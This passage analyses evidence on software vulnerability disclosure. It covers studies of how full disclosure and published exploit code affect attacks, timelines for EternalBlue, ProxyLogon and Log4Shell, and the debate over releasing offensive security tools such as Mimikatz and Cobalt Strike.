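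Attacks spread faster and further under full disclosure, but they also ended sooner. In terms of Schneier's graph of danger against time, full disclosure made the curve taller and narrower without much changing the area under it. Ransbotham and Mitra (2013), in *The Impact of Immediate Disclosure on Attack Diffusion and Volume*, found that the total number of attacks fell slightly. They think attacks end sooner because firms protect themselves faster and attackers then move on to other flaws, so they don't read their results as a case against full disclosure.

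If the first break-in at a firm does most of the damage, the same number of attacks does more harm when spread over more firms. Full disclosure also had a greater effect when people were reporting many flaws at once, perhaps because attackers take advantage of busy defenders. If that still holds, full disclosure is riskier in 2026, when defenders have far more flaws to deal with.

These two studies come closest to isolating the effect of publication, because both compare it with something else happening over the same period. In both, though, the published flaws may have been different to begin with. A researcher may publish in full because the software's maker is ignoring her, and a maker that ignores researchers probably also patches slowly. Intrusion detection systems also need a signature before they can raise an alert, and full disclosure may let their makers write one sooner, so attacks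 could appear to start earlier when only the detection did. An experiment would settle most of this. An organisation that reports hundreds of flaws, such as Google Project Zero, could randomly choose which proofs of concept to publish 30 days after the patch and which after 90, then count the attacks on each group.

### Published exploit code

Low-skill attackers depend on published exploits, but most flaws never get one. *Historical Analysis of Exploit Availability Timelines* (Householder, Chrabaszcz and colleagues, 2020), led from Carnegie Mellon, the home of CERT/CC, studied 75,807 flaws over six years. Only 3,164 had a public exploit. Half of those exploits came out within two days of the flaw's publication, but others took so long that the mean was 91 days. The type of flaw considerably affected the likelihood of an exploit, while a high severity score raised it only slightly.

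Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) found exploit code for 19% of the flaws it recorded in the first half of 2026, compared with about 4% in Householder and colleagues' study. AI may have made exploits more common since that study, but Flashpoint also collects from more places, so the two figures don't show a trend.

Exploits often appear before people who are slow to patch have installed the fix. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, matched 11,079 public exploits to known flaws. Of those exploits, 14% appeared before the patch and another 23% within a week after it.

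The most direct evidence that exploit code leads to attacks comes from Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, which covers nearly 60,000 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Kenna, which sold software for deciding which flaws to fix first, commissioned the analysis from the Cyentia Institute, a research firm. Exploit code existed for 6.5% of the flaws, and sensors had recorded attacks on 3.7%. For 1.3% of the flaws, there were both exploit code and recorded attacks.

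By these figures, attackers used about 20% of the flaws that had public code and about 2.6% of those without it. Among the flaws they used, those with public code had nearly 15 times as much attack activity and were attacked at six times as many organisations. But about two-thirds of the attacked flaws had no public code. Some of those are so simple that an attacker doesn't need code. When the analysts looked only at flaws that let an attacker run commands remotely, the gap in attack activity grew to nearly 30-fold.

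Some of this 15-fold gap in attacks would exist even if nobody ever published an exploit. People write exploits for flaws that are easy to exploit and are in popular software, and attackers like the same flaws for the same reasons.

Kenna's analysts also compared exploits published before the patch with exploits published after it. When the code came first, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier. People also patched slightly more slowly, taking an average of 63 days instead of 53, so the analysts found no support for the idea that early code speeds up patching. This conflicts with Ransbotham and Mitra's explanation for attacks ending sooner, though the two studies are more than ten years apart and make different comparisons.

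The second explanation was that early exploit code only helps defenders notice attacks that are already happening. But the signatures that detect attacks came out later when the exploit preceded the patch. Less than 0.2% of all recorded attack activity fell on the day a signature was released, and the rest built up over months, which suggests that most attackers came later. However, for 17% of the attacked flaws, the first known attack was on the day of the signature's release. Attackers had probably been exploiting those flaws for some time, and defenders had just become able to detect them.

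Kenna's claim to have ruled out every other explanation for the 98 days goes too far. Exploit code sometimes appears before a patch because somebody has caught attackers already using the flaw. In that case, the early attacks led to the early publication, and the comparison reverses cause and effect.

### How soon attacks come now

Google's *M-Trends 2026* estimates that the flaws attackers exploited in 2025 came under attack an average of seven days before they were patched. Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* puts the average at 63 days after the patch in 2018 and one day before it in 2024.

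The average can be negative even when most flaws are first attacked after the patch. If attackers start on nine flaws five days after the patch and on a tenth 115 days before it, the average is also minus seven days. A first attack can also come before the patch when most attackers don't yet know about the flaw. At least two groups used one set of flaws in Microsoft's SharePoint before the patches of July 2025, and at least three more started only after the patches came out.

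The number of zero-days has not risen steadily in the same way. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) reports that Google counted 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows* (2026) reports that Google identified who had used 42 of the 90 and linked 18 to companies that sell surveillance tools. These companies' customers usually target particular people, so such flaws are a good example of knowledge that only a few attackers have.

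VulnCheck, a company that tracks exploited flaws, reports a much longer delay. Its *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) lists 495 flaws for which evidence of attacks first appeared in the first half of 2026. The median time from publication to that evidence was 80 days, down from 120 in 2025. For 23.4% of the flaws, the evidence appeared on or before the day of publication, down from 28.9% in 2025.

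A third source is CISA's public catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Rapid7's *Threat Landscape Report Infographic* says the median time for a flaw to reach the catalogue fell from 8.5 days to 5.

| Source | What the clock measures | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Google | From the patch to the first attack, mean | −7 days |
| VulnCheck | From publication to the first evidence of an attack, median | 80 days |
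| Rapid7 | Until CISA lists the flaw, median | 5 days |

The figures differ mainly because they cover different flaws. Google's investigators mostly see serious break-ins at large organisations. A third of the flaws on VulnCheck's list are in systems for running websites, many of them in small WordPress add-ons that attackers may not exploit for months. CISA's catalogue is much shorter than the private lists. Flashpoint counted 239 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, and CISA listed 82. VulnCheck recorded attacks on its decoy machines using 61 of the 495 flaws on its list, and only 12 of those 61 were in CISA's catalogue.

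The date CISA lists a flaw is also a poor guide to when it was first attacked. Ready-made tools for exploiting a flaw often exist days, weeks or even years before the listing, according to runZero, a company that scans networks. Still, the delay has become shorter in all three sources. This could be because attackers are faster, more people are looking for attacks, or both.

### Two base rates

VulnCheck's 23.4% is a share of the flaws that attackers are known to have used, so it is not the chance that attackers already know about any given flaw. The 495 flaws equal about 1.4% of the roughly 35,000 published in the same six months. About 116 of the 495 had evidence of attacks by the day of publication, or about one for every 300 flaws published.

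For every 10,000 published flaws, these rates give:

| | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Published | 10,000 |
| Known to be used by attackers at some point | 140 |
| Known to be used by the day of publication | 33 |

A researcher who has just found a flaw and seen no sign of an attack doesn't know whether it will be one of the 140, so her estimate should start at 33 in 10,000 rather than 33 in 140. She should raise that estimate if the flaw is easy to find or affects something attackers especially want, such as a popular firewall.

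Even the 33 may be too many for her purposes. Some of these attacks came on the day of publication, so the attackers may have learned of the flaw from the announcement. VulnCheck uses the date the flaw's CVE entry appeared, and a patch may already have been public by then. In other cases, the flaw became public only because somebody caught an attack and worked out how it was done, so no researcher had to decide whether to publish a flaw that attackers might already know about. Kenna used a stricter test in an older study, summarised in Help Net Security's *The effectiveness of vulnerability disclosure and exploit development*, and found that attackers had used about 7% of the flaws before there was a CVE entry, a patch or any published exploit code.

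Sensors miss attacks, especially careful ones against a few targets. If they missed nine out of every ten flaws that attackers use before publication, the true figure would still be only 330 in 10,000 flaws, or 3.3%. Sensors also can't detect when an attacker knows about a flaw but saves it for later or never uses it, so attack data can't rule out a large private stock of the kind RAND studied. It does show that if attackers usually know about flaws before publication, they hardly ever use them that early.

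The low rate of exploitation also weakens the case against publishing. If attackers never exploit about 98% or 99% of published flaws, most publications do no visible harm, whoever knew about the flaw beforehand. The danger comes from a small number of flaws that are easy to exploit and common on the internet. According to the same summary of Kenna's study, more than 80% of exploited flaws have a patch by the time of publication, so in those cases the harm falls mainly on people who have not yet installed the patch.

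### Flaws found with AI

Garrity also collected 1,061 flaws that AI tools helped to find. Attackers had used 14 of them, or 1.3%, which is about the same as the 1.4% for all flaws. He concludes that AI-discovered flaws are not especially dangerous.

The two percentages are not quite comparable, because the 14 come from a fixed set of 1,061 flaws, while the 495 include flaws published in earlier years that attackers only started using in 2026. During those six months, about 200 flaws came under attack within a month of publication, roughly 0.6% of the number published. Flaws found with AI were about twice as likely as others to come under attack if that 0.6% is the fairer comparison, and about as likely if the percentage based on the 495 is. With only 14 cases, the difference could also be due to chance.

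There has also been little time for attacks to appear. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that Project Glasswing, Anthropic's large search for flaws, began only in April, and that similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI followed in May. By VulnCheck's count, only 126 of Anthropic's findings had been published as CVE entries, and attackers had used one of them.

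These numbers seem to conflict with the view of some maintainers that any flaw an AI tool finds is effectively public. If attackers were finding the same flaws with the same tools and using them, more than 14 should have shown up. But attackers may be finding them and ignoring most, since they ignore most flaws of every kind. The number of flaws published rose by 45% from the previous six months, while the number attacked within a month of publication stayed close to 200, as in 2024 and 2025. This may be because attackers already had enough flaws to use.

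## Three cases: EternalBlue, ProxyLogon and Log4Shell

Averages over thousands of flaws can't show who knew about one flaw on a particular day. Investigators have worked this out fairly closely for a few famous flaws. EternalBlue, ProxyLogon and Log4Shell all led to attacks around the world, but the number of attackers who had an exploit beforehand varied widely.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an NSA exploit for a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files over a network. It lets an attacker take over a computer without the user clicking on anything. The NSA kept the flaw secret for years, although some of its staff thought the tool was so powerful that they wanted to tell Microsoft, according to SC Magazine's *Global outcry following NSA's handling of hacking tool which led to WannaCry*.

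| Date | What happened | Who could use the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Before August 2016 | The NSA uses EternalBlue in secret, and somebody obtains a copy | The NSA and whoever had the copy |
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers start releasing NSA tools and offer the rest to the highest bidder | The same, and any secret buyer |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft patches all the Windows versions it still supports | The same, and any expert who could rebuild the exploit from the patch |
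| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue with other tools | Anyone |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry worm starts to spread | Anyone |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft releases emergency patches for older Windows versions | Anyone |
| June 2017 | NotPetya spreads with the help of the same exploit | Anyone |

WannaCry encrypted people's files and demanded a ransom. It hit 240,000 machines on the first day, according to *Exposing the Fallacies of Security by Obscurity* (Johnson, 2017), and more than 300,000 within days, according to SC Magazine. NotPetya looked like ransomware but mainly destroyed data. Both attacks caused billions of dollars in damage, according to Axios' *China-linked group used NSA hacking tools before they leaked* (2019).

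At least one other group had part of the NSA's knowledge a year before the leak. Symantec's *Buckeye* reports that the spy group of that name, which Axios links to China, attacked a target in Hong Kong on 31 March 2016 and an educational institution in Belgium an hour later. The group installed a version of DoublePulsar, an NSA program that gives an attacker a hidden way back into a computer. To get in, it used its own exploit for two Windows flaws. EternalRomance and EternalSynergy, two other NSA exploits that the Shadow Brokers later published, use one of these flaws. The other was a zero-day that Microsoft did not patch until March 2019. Nobody has shown that Buckeye had EternalBlue, which uses a related flaw.

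Symantec's best-supported explanation is that Buckeye rebuilt the tools from network traffic it had captured, perhaps during an NSA attack, so the group probably didn't find the shared flaw by searching for it. Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* makes the same assumption about Buckeye, and reports strong evidence that a second China-linked group, APT31, had the actual files of another NSA exploit. An agency that uses an exploit has to send it to the target, which may record it. Counts of rediscovery don't include flaws learned this way or through theft.

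In 2016, it was partly true that attackers already knew about these flaws. Symantec found Buckeye's exploit in attacks between March 2016 and August 2017, but only on five countries or territories. Eric Chien of Symantec told CBS News he was surprised that the group had used the tools for two years without anyone noticing.

The public release had a much larger effect. Experts could have built an exploit from the patch during the 31 days before the release, but no worm appeared in that time. WannaCry appeared 28 days after the release and, according to Johnson, used two of the published exploits. The release gave WannaCry's writers tested tools that they could not simply have copied from a patch. A newspaper report that Johnson cites attributes WannaCry to North Korea, so even a government's hackers seem to have benefited from the release.

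The exploit might not have stayed secret even without the release. The Shadow Brokers had already tried to auction their collection, and a buyer might have written a worm too. Someone might also have built an exploit from the patch later in the year. Still, two huge attacks used the same published exploit within three months. That is hard to explain without the publication, which probably caused most of the growth in attacks.

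Johnson thinks the leak strengthens the case for full disclosure. He argues that a government's secret flaws will get out sooner or later, and that the maker can't fix a flaw it hasn't heard of. He also notes that within hours of the leak, defenders had rules for detecting the attacks. His first argument is a good reason to tell Microsoft early, but that doesn't require anyone to publish an exploit. Defenders had the patch for a month before the leak and the detection rules for four weeks after it, yet WannaCry still infected hundreds of thousands of computers. Older versions of Windows had no patch until the day after WannaCry struck.

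### ProxyLogon

ProxyLogon is a group of flaws in Exchange, Microsoft's email server software. Together they let an attacker take over a server from the internet without a password. KrebsOnSecurity (2021) and Unit 42 reconstructed most of the timeline.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 10–30 December 2020 | DEVCORE, a Taiwanese security firm, finds two of the flaws |
| 3 January 2021 | Earliest attack that investigators later found in their records |
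| 5 January | DEVCORE reports the flaws to Microsoft |
| 27 January and 2 February | Two security firms, Dubex and Volexity, tell Microsoft about attacks |
| 23 February | Microsoft sends proof-of-concept code to some of its security partners |
| 26–28 February | Attackers scan the whole internet for Exchange servers, and several groups break in |
| 2 March | Microsoft releases the patches, a week earlier than planned |
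| 10 March | A researcher publishes an exploit on GitHub, and GitHub removes it |
| 12 March | Microsoft reports attempts to install ransomware |

Orange Tsai, the DEVCORE researcher who reported the flaws, tweeted that day that he hoped there was "no bug collision or duplicate", as Unit 42 recounts. But attackers had started exploiting the flaws at least two days earlier, so they can't have learned of them from his report. They may have started in 2020. The US Department of Justice's *Prolific Chinese State-Sponsored Contract Hacker Extradited from Italy*, from April 2026, alleges that Xu Zewei and others began exploiting Exchange flaws late that year for China's Ministry of State Security. No court has yet tested the allegation.

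The flaws had been in Exchange for more than ten years, yet DEVCORE and the attackers apparently found them within weeks of each other. Unless someone stole DEVCORE's work in December, this was a case of rediscovery. It would look very unlikely in a rough estimate based only on the number of flaws and the number of searchers. It makes more sense if both turned to Exchange at the same time for the same reasons, as Ozment's searchers did with graphics libraries.

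Attackers knew about ProxyLogon before anyone published it, but at first there were few of them. Packet Storm's *Vexing Mystery Surrounds 0 Day Attacks On Exchange Servers* reports that the security company FireEye saw three clusters of activity from January, though these could overlap with groups that other companies track under different names. Schneier on Security's *More on the Chinese Zero-Day Microsoft Exchange Hack* quotes the computer scientist Nick Weaver, who described the early attacks as relatively subtle and aimed at particular targets.

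Then, in the last days of February, the exploit spread. ESET's *Exchange servers under siege from at least 10 APT groups* (2021) names four spy groups that probably had it before the patch: Tick, LuckyMouse, Calypso and Winnti. Matthieu Faou, who led the research, pointed out that groups attacking before the patch could not have built their exploit from it. Unit 42 found six different passwords on the web shells that attackers installed at this time. (A web shell is a small program that lets an attacker control a server through a web browser.)

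Investigators suspected a leak. Microsoft shares advance details of flaws with about 80 security companies, roughly ten of them in China, so they can prepare protection for their customers. Some of these companies received proof-of-concept code on 23 February. Tools used in the wave of attacks that began about five days later resembled that code, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Security Affairs' *Is there a link between Microsoft Exchange exploits and PoC code*. One of the web-shell passwords was "orange", possibly a reference to Tsai but also an ordinary word. According to Gizmodo, Microsoft told reporters it had seen "no indications" of a leak from inside the company, which would leave its partners as the possible source.

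Help Net Security's *As attacks on Exchange servers escalate, Microsoft investigates potential PoC exploit leak* mentions other explanations. The first group may have sold or shared the exploit, or one organisation may have supplied all the groups. Weaver thought that the first attackers knew or guessed that their exploit would soon be worthless, so they used it as widely as they could. If so, the rush started before anything was public. Microsoft's partners were suspected again in July 2025, when attackers began probing SharePoint servers hours after some partners had received details of new flaws, according to MSPoweruser's *Microsoft Probes MAPP Leak After Chinese Hackers Exploit SharePoint Flaws*. If partners did leak what they received in either case, attackers learned about the flaw through the embargo itself.

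The announcement on 2 March then brought in more attackers. Faou said ESET saw many more groups attacking from the next day, and one campaign targeted about 650 servers within hours of the patch. By 10 March, ESET had counted more than ten groups and found web shells on more than 5,000 servers in over 115 countries, though it could count only what its own products detected. On 5 March, KrebsOnSecurity had already reported at least 30,000 victims in the United States and hundreds of thousands worldwide. These figures were quick estimates from people in the industry. The FBI now says the Chinese campaign compromised more than 12,700 American organisations.

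Microsoft might have prevented some of this by warning customers earlier. It had one report of attacks by 27 January and another by 2 February. Google's seven-day rule for flaws under attack would have required it to publish a patch or advice no later than about 9 February, more than two weeks before the mass scanning. Microsoft's *Multiple Security Updates Released for Exchange Server* (2021) dates its page of temporary protections to 5 March and a one-click tool for applying them to 15 March. A warning in February would have let administrators take their servers off the internet, though it would also have told other attackers where to look and might have made the first group hurry sooner. Because attackers already knew about the flaws, there was a strong argument for publishing advice in early February, which administrators could have followed without an exploit.

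### The exploit that GitHub removed

On 10 March Nguyen Jang, a security researcher, posted a proof of concept for ProxyLogon on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. GitHub soon took it down. A spokesperson said the reason was that attackers were exploiting the flaw, according to CyberScoop's *GitHub removes researcher's Exchange Server exploit, sparking industry debate*. Many researchers suspected that GitHub had acted because the flaw was in a product made by Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

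Jang said that his code would prompt organisations to patch. Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, agreed that an exploit can have that effect. Others replied that small organisations often can't patch quickly, whatever the incentive. Matt Graeber of the security firm Red Canary thought that researchers should study exploits privately and publish only the resulting defensive advice. The security company Tenable, in *GitHub's Role in, and Responsibility to, the Security Community*, complained that the removal kept defenders from analysing the code while attackers were breaking into large numbers of servers.

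The argument that attackers already know was about as strong here as it ever gets. By then at least ten groups were using the flaws, and they had infected as many as 100,000 servers, according to Packet Storm's *Critics Fume After Github Removes Exploit Code For Exchange Vulnerabilities*. Yet nearly all the groups ESET saw were spies. The one exception seemed to be a gang that mined cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Faou expected ransomware gangs to get the exploit sooner or later, which means he didn't think they generally had it yet. Jang therefore published when a large number of ordinary criminals could still learn from the exploit, even though the most skilled attackers could not.

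But GitHub's removal of Jang's code probably made little difference to attackers or defenders. Jang told a reporter that the code would crash "with many of errors" and that he had published it to troll readers, according to Malwarebytes' *ProxyLogon PoC becomes a game of whack-a-mole* (2021). Another researcher soon released an exploit that needed only slight changes to work. Jang's code also remained available on other sites, such as GitLab, according to Vumetric's *Microsoft's GitHub under fire after disappearing proof-of-concept exploit* (2021).

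Microsoft reported the ransomware attempts two days after Jang's post, but the timing is weak evidence that his code caused them. Criminals may have built their own exploit from the patch, which had been out for over a week. They may also have used web shells left by earlier attackers, since the patch did not remove those. ESET saw the cryptocurrency miners on servers that somebody had already attacked.

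There's no sign that the exploit sped up patching either. On 9 March Microsoft said that 100,000 of the world's 400,000 Exchange servers were still unpatched. If all 400,000 were vulnerable on 2 March, their owners had patched about 43,000 a day without any public exploit. On 12 March Microsoft counted 82,000 unpatched servers exposed to the internet, a fall of about 6,000 a day. The rate would have dropped anyway, because careful administrators patch first, and the two counts may not cover the same servers. But most of the owners who patched had done so before the exploit was published.

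GitHub asked for comments on its rules in April and changed them in June. The new policy bans using the site in direct support of attacks and lets GitHub intervene when attackers use it to deliver exploits, according to Vumetric's *GitHub's new policies allow removal of PoC exploits used in attacks* (2021).

### Log4Shell

Log4j is a free component that programs written in Java use to keep a log of what they do. Developers have built it into thousands of products. In 2013 the volunteers who maintain it accepted a feature that let it look up information on other computers while writing to the log. The feature created the flaw known as Log4Shell, because Log4j carried out lookup instructions even when they came from a stranger.

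Programs often log whatever a visitor sends them, such as a name or a search term, so an attacker could send a short piece of text that made the server fetch code from the attacker's computer and run it. The attacker didn't need to know how the server's memory was laid out, and almost the same text worked on very different products, so anyone who saw an example could copy it. A researcher can usually describe a flaw and withhold the exploit, but a clear example of Log4Shell was already most of the exploit.

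The official timeline comes from the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), the first report from a panel the US government set up to study major security failures.

| Date (2021) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24 November | An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba privately reports the flaw to the Apache Software Foundation, which supports Log4j, and includes a proof of concept |
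| 29–30 November | Log4j's developers start working on a fix in public on GitHub |
| 1–2 December | Two companies record the first attempts to trigger the flaw |
| 6 December | Apache posts a test version of the patched release, without a security notice |
| 9 December | A Chinese security firm posts a partly blacked-out picture of an exploit on WeChat, and somebody reveals the flaw on Twitter |
| 10 December | Apache releases the patch, earlier than planned |
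| 14–28 December | Apache releases three more updates for further flaws that researchers have found in Log4j |

The best evidence that attackers already knew about Log4Shell was probably activity by someone checking the original report of the flaw. The Record's *Log4Shell attacks began two weeks ago, Cisco and Cloudflare say* (2021) dated the first attacks to 1 and 2 December, but one technology company told the Cyber Safety Review Board that the activity it saw on those days matched tests of the Alibaba engineer's own proof of concept. The Board also examined classified information and found no other confirmed use before 9 December, including by China, Iran, North Korea or Russia. An attacker could still have used the flaw without leaving a trace.

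Attackers could have known about the flaw earlier. Researchers had warned about the lookup system behind it since 2015, and a talk at the 2016 Black Hat conference showed how to run code through that system. For years, an attacker only had to notice that Log4j used it on text from strangers. From 29 November, the developers' work on a fix was public on GitHub and pointed to the flaw more directly, yet ten days passed without a confirmed attack. The Board thinks it reasonable to suppose that the WeChat post came from someone who had studied the test version, though it could not confirm this.

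Attacks followed the disclosure almost immediately. Graham-Cumming and Martinho's *Exploitation of Log4j CVE-2021-44228 before public disclosure* gives figures from Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites. Cloudflare had recorded three attempts on 1 December and then none until 9 December, when one came nine minutes after the tweet. It blocked an average of 5,483 requests a minute on 10 December and 27,439 a minute on 12 December. The requests it blocked from 10 to 13 December add up to about 110 million.

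Many of those requests came from researchers looking for vulnerable servers. The internet company Akamai estimated that about 57% of the activity it saw in the first week came from known malicious sources. Serious harm was also rarer than the number of attempts suggests. Ransomware gangs and government hackers used Log4Shell, but in July 2022 the Board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through it. The Board described exploitation as generally lower than many experts had predicted, though it admitted that nobody had reliable figures. Even so, one US government department spent 33,000 hours on its response.

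Even without the posts of 9 December, Apache would soon have released the patch, and the announcement would have shown everyone where to look. Working exploits would probably have followed within hours because the flaw was so simple. The early disclosure therefore deprived defenders of a head start of perhaps a few days. Most could not have made much use of it, because Log4j was built into other products and many organisations didn't know where they had it. Nearly all the attacks resulted from publication, but most would have happened even if the publication had been orderly.

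### The cases side by side

| | EternalBlue | ProxyLogon | Log4Shell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known attacker | The NSA; Buckeye had a related exploit by March 2016 | A spy group, by 3 January 2021 | None confirmed before 9 December 2021 |
| Patch | 14 March 2017 | 2 March 2021 | 10 December 2021 |
| Public exploit | 14 April 2017 | 10 March 2021, and a better one within days | 9 December 2021 |
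| Known scale before the exploit was public | A few secret operations | Tens of thousands of servers | Three attempts at Cloudflare, probably tests |
| Known scale afterwards | More than 300,000 computers from WannaCry alone | Ransomware attempts, but no separate count of new victims | About 110 million blocked requests at Cloudflare in four days |
| Growth due to the exploit code | Probably most of it | Little | Nearly all the attempts used it, but most would have come within days anyway |

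The last row is a judgement. It is firmest for EternalBlue, because the exploit was published a month after the patch. For Log4Shell, the exploit, the patch and the news coverage all arrived within about a day, so no count of attacks can separate their effects. For ProxyLogon, the patch came eight days before Jang's code, but by then the White House had commented on the attacks, and criminals as well as administrators were reading newspaper reports from around the world that huge numbers of servers were vulnerable.

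How much publishing an exploit helps attackers also depends on how hard it is to write. Log4Shell needed so little skill to exploit that withholding exploit code could have delayed attackers only briefly. EternalBlue took real expertise to write but almost none to reuse, so publishing it helped other attackers far more.

### The cases that nobody remembers

People remember these three flaws because the results were so bad, which makes them a poor guide to what usually happens when someone publishes an exploit. By Kenna's figures, attackers used only about one in five of the flaws that had public exploit code. Even a flaw that seems just as dangerous may lead to little harm. In May 2019 Microsoft patched BlueKeep, a Windows flaw that a worm could have used to spread without anyone's help, and in September the Metasploit project published an exploit for it. Many people expected another WannaCry,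 but no worm appeared. The best-known attacks that followed tried to install cryptocurrency miners and often crashed the computer instead.

These three famous cases also exaggerate how often attackers know about a flaw before the public does, since a flaw is more likely to become famous if spies were already using it. Attackers were using two of the three flaws before they became public, but VulnCheck's data show attacks on or before the day of publication for only about one in 300 published flaws.

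But famous cases also leave out the times when publication worked. If a researcher publishes a flaw and everyone patches it before an attacker who secretly knew about it can do much damage, there is no outbreak to investigate. The closest example in these cases is Buckeye's zero-day. Symantec caught the group's exploit and reported the flaw to Microsoft in September 2018, and Microsoft patched it six months later. Within eleven days of the patch, somebody had compiled a new version of the exploit tool.

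## The dispute over releasing attack tools to the public

Windows computers with the March patch were safe from WannaCry. NotPetya, six weeks later, could infect patched computers too, because it also collected passwords on one machine and used them to log in to the next. It did this with code based on Mimikatz, a free program anyone could download. Like Mimikatz, many attack tools remain useful after any single patch. They try passwords, move around inside a network or hide an intruder's connection, and some keep working for years. On Schneier's graph of danger against time, publishing a flaw adds a peak that shrinks as people patch, while publishing a tool can raise the whole curve for a long time.

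People who release attack tools make much the same argument as those who publish flaws. They say attackers already have such tools or could build them.

### From SATAN to Cobalt Strike

In April 1995 Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema released SATAN, a free program that scanned a network for known weaknesses, to let administrators see their networks as an intruder would. Its documentation argued that limiting who gets security tools makes things worse, because criminals obtain them anyway and honest people go without. Newspapers predicted a wave of break-ins that never came. Defenders had some warning, since CERT published an advisory two days before the release and a US government team offered Courtney, a program that detected SATAN's scans.

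Later tools did more than look for weaknesses:

| Tool | First release | What it does | Reason its authors gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back Orifice | 1998 | Controls a Windows computer from a distance | To expose how little security Windows 95 and 98 had |
| Metasploit | 2003 | Runs ready-made exploits from a single program | To help researchers, testers and people who write detection rules |
| Mimikatz | 2011 | Extracts passwords from a Windows computer's memory | To prove to Microsoft that the weakness mattered |
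| Cobalt Strike | 2012 | Imitates an intruder who is already inside a network | To let defenders practise against a realistic attack |

Mimikatz is probably the best example for both sides. Its author, the French programmer Benjamin Delpy, had told Microsoft that Windows kept passwords in memory in a form an intruder could recover. Microsoft replied that the intruder would first need control of the computer, so Delpy published a tool that recovered the passwords. Two years later Microsoft stopped Windows from keeping those passwords by default, and it later added a stronger protection called Credential Guard. Publicity seems to have forced Microsoft to fix the problem, as Schneier said it would. But many organisations kept older versions of Windows or left the protections off, and NotPetya was still able to use Mimikatz six years after its release.

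### The quarrel of 2019 and 2020

The argument resumed in late 2019, mostly on Twitter. Andrew Thompson, of the security company Mandiant, wrote that there was "no viable justification" for releasing attack tools to everyone on the internet, according to *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), a hostile reply. But in a passage that Miessler quotes in *comparing offensive security tooling and gun control*, Thompson agreed that the tools help penetration testers, whom organisations pay to break into their systems, and that such testing improves security.

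The critics mainly argued that free tools save attackers money. An attacker who takes a free tool doesn't have to pay programmers to write one, and loses nothing by abandoning it once defenders recognise it. *Should there be restrictions on the release of hacking tools?* (2019), a list of arguments for and against, also describes such tools as "deniable". If dozens of groups use the same program, investigators who find it on a victim's computer can't tell from that who broke in.

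Supporters of release had several replies. In one that Miessler quotes, they argued that if advanced groups stopped using Empire, a free tool for controlling Windows computers, "they'll create something unknown for themselves". This partly repeats the claim that attackers can manage without the publication. It also suggests that security teams are better off when attackers use a program the teams have already studied.

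Others stressed that companies need attack tools to test whether their alarms work, and that free tools let people without money learn the trade. Privacy International's *In Defense of Offensive Hacking Tools* adds that a successful break-in by an honest hacker disproves a company's claim that its product is secure. *Security Conversation* argues that a piece of attack research may be meant for the five people in the world who understand it and can act on it. One of its examples is Firesheep, a 2010 browser add-on that let anyone on a shared wireless network take over other people's logins. Websites could already have prevented this by encrypting their traffic, and several large ones did so after the tool came out.

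The training argument and the Firesheep example are both about the benefits of releasing attack tools, so they don't depend on what attackers already know. Someone could accept both while admitting that a tool will teach thousands of criminals something new.

Critics were especially impatient with the claim that criminals would build the tools anyway. A tweet in the show notes of *2020-009-Dave Kennedy, Offensive Tool release (Part 1)* (2020), a podcast, calls it a "terrible argument" to do something harmful because somebody else eventually will. Another comes from someone whose employer had a dozen full-time detection engineers and analysts. He wrote that even they struggled to keep up with new tools, and asked how the arms race helped smaller organisations. (The notes add that he later found it hard to see release as harmful on balance.)

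In *Utilitarian Nightmare*, Caudill (2020) asked whether it is ethical to release tools that let attackers use vulnerabilities they otherwise couldn't. This question is about low-skill attackers, so the reply that experts will build their own tools doesn't answer it.

### Litvak's map of who used what

Paul Litvak, a researcher at the security company Intezer, thought the two sides had been arguing for years with very little evidence, so he set out to gather some (Litvak, 2020, *VB2020*). He started with published reports that linked hacking groups to particular open-source tools. But such reports often miss code libraries, which programmers build into their own programs. He therefore wrote software that compiled dozens of attack libraries in many ways, recorded the patterns of machine code, and searched Intezer's malware collection for them. The project covered 129 tools, according to the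 news report *malware gangs love open source* (2020).

The tools that attackers adopted most widely were libraries for hiding code inside another running program and software for controlling a computer remotely. Mimikatz was the dominant tool for moving through a network. Free password stealers were less popular because, according to Litvak, criminals could get better ones on underground forums. Attackers also tended to avoid tools that took real understanding to use, even powerful ones.

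Petty criminals used the free tools, but so did spy groups that could certainly have written their own. That weakens the argument that capable attackers lose nothing when nobody publishes, because a group that can build a tool may still prefer to spend its programmers' time on something else. For example, an expert group might spend two months a year building tools and break into one target in each of the other ten. With a free tool, it could break into 12 targets a year instead of 10.

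Defenders may recognise the free tool, however. If they stop more than two of the 12 attacks, and would have stopped none made with the group's own tools, the group ends up with fewer than ten successes. This is the strongest argument for wanting attackers to use public tools. But a group that noticed it was succeeding less often would return to its own tools, so groups that keep using free ones presumably find that they save more than they lose.

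The Daily Swig's *Malware cartographers offer their insights* reports that Intezer found many almost undetected programs belonging to Lazarus, a North Korean group, by searching for a free library that the group had built into them. Litvak recommended writing detection rules for the code of popular attack libraries, because machine code is harder to disguise than the text inside a program.

He also suggested that tool authors could make a tool complicated enough to put off people who don't understand it, or at least build in unusual default values that reveal its use. Mimikatz, for example, can forge the digital tickets that let users into a Windows network, and by default its tickets are valid for ten years, far longer than any real one. An attacker who knows about this default can change it, so it mostly exposes people who run the tool without understanding it.

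Making a tool complicated would have the same bias, but it would shut out students and administrators with little time. An expert can also release a simpler version of someone else's complicated tool.

Litvak's map is of little use for estimating the size of the harm. It records which groups used a tool, but not how many attacks they made with it or what they would have done without it. It also leaves out undetected malware, so free tools probably look more common among expert groups than they are.

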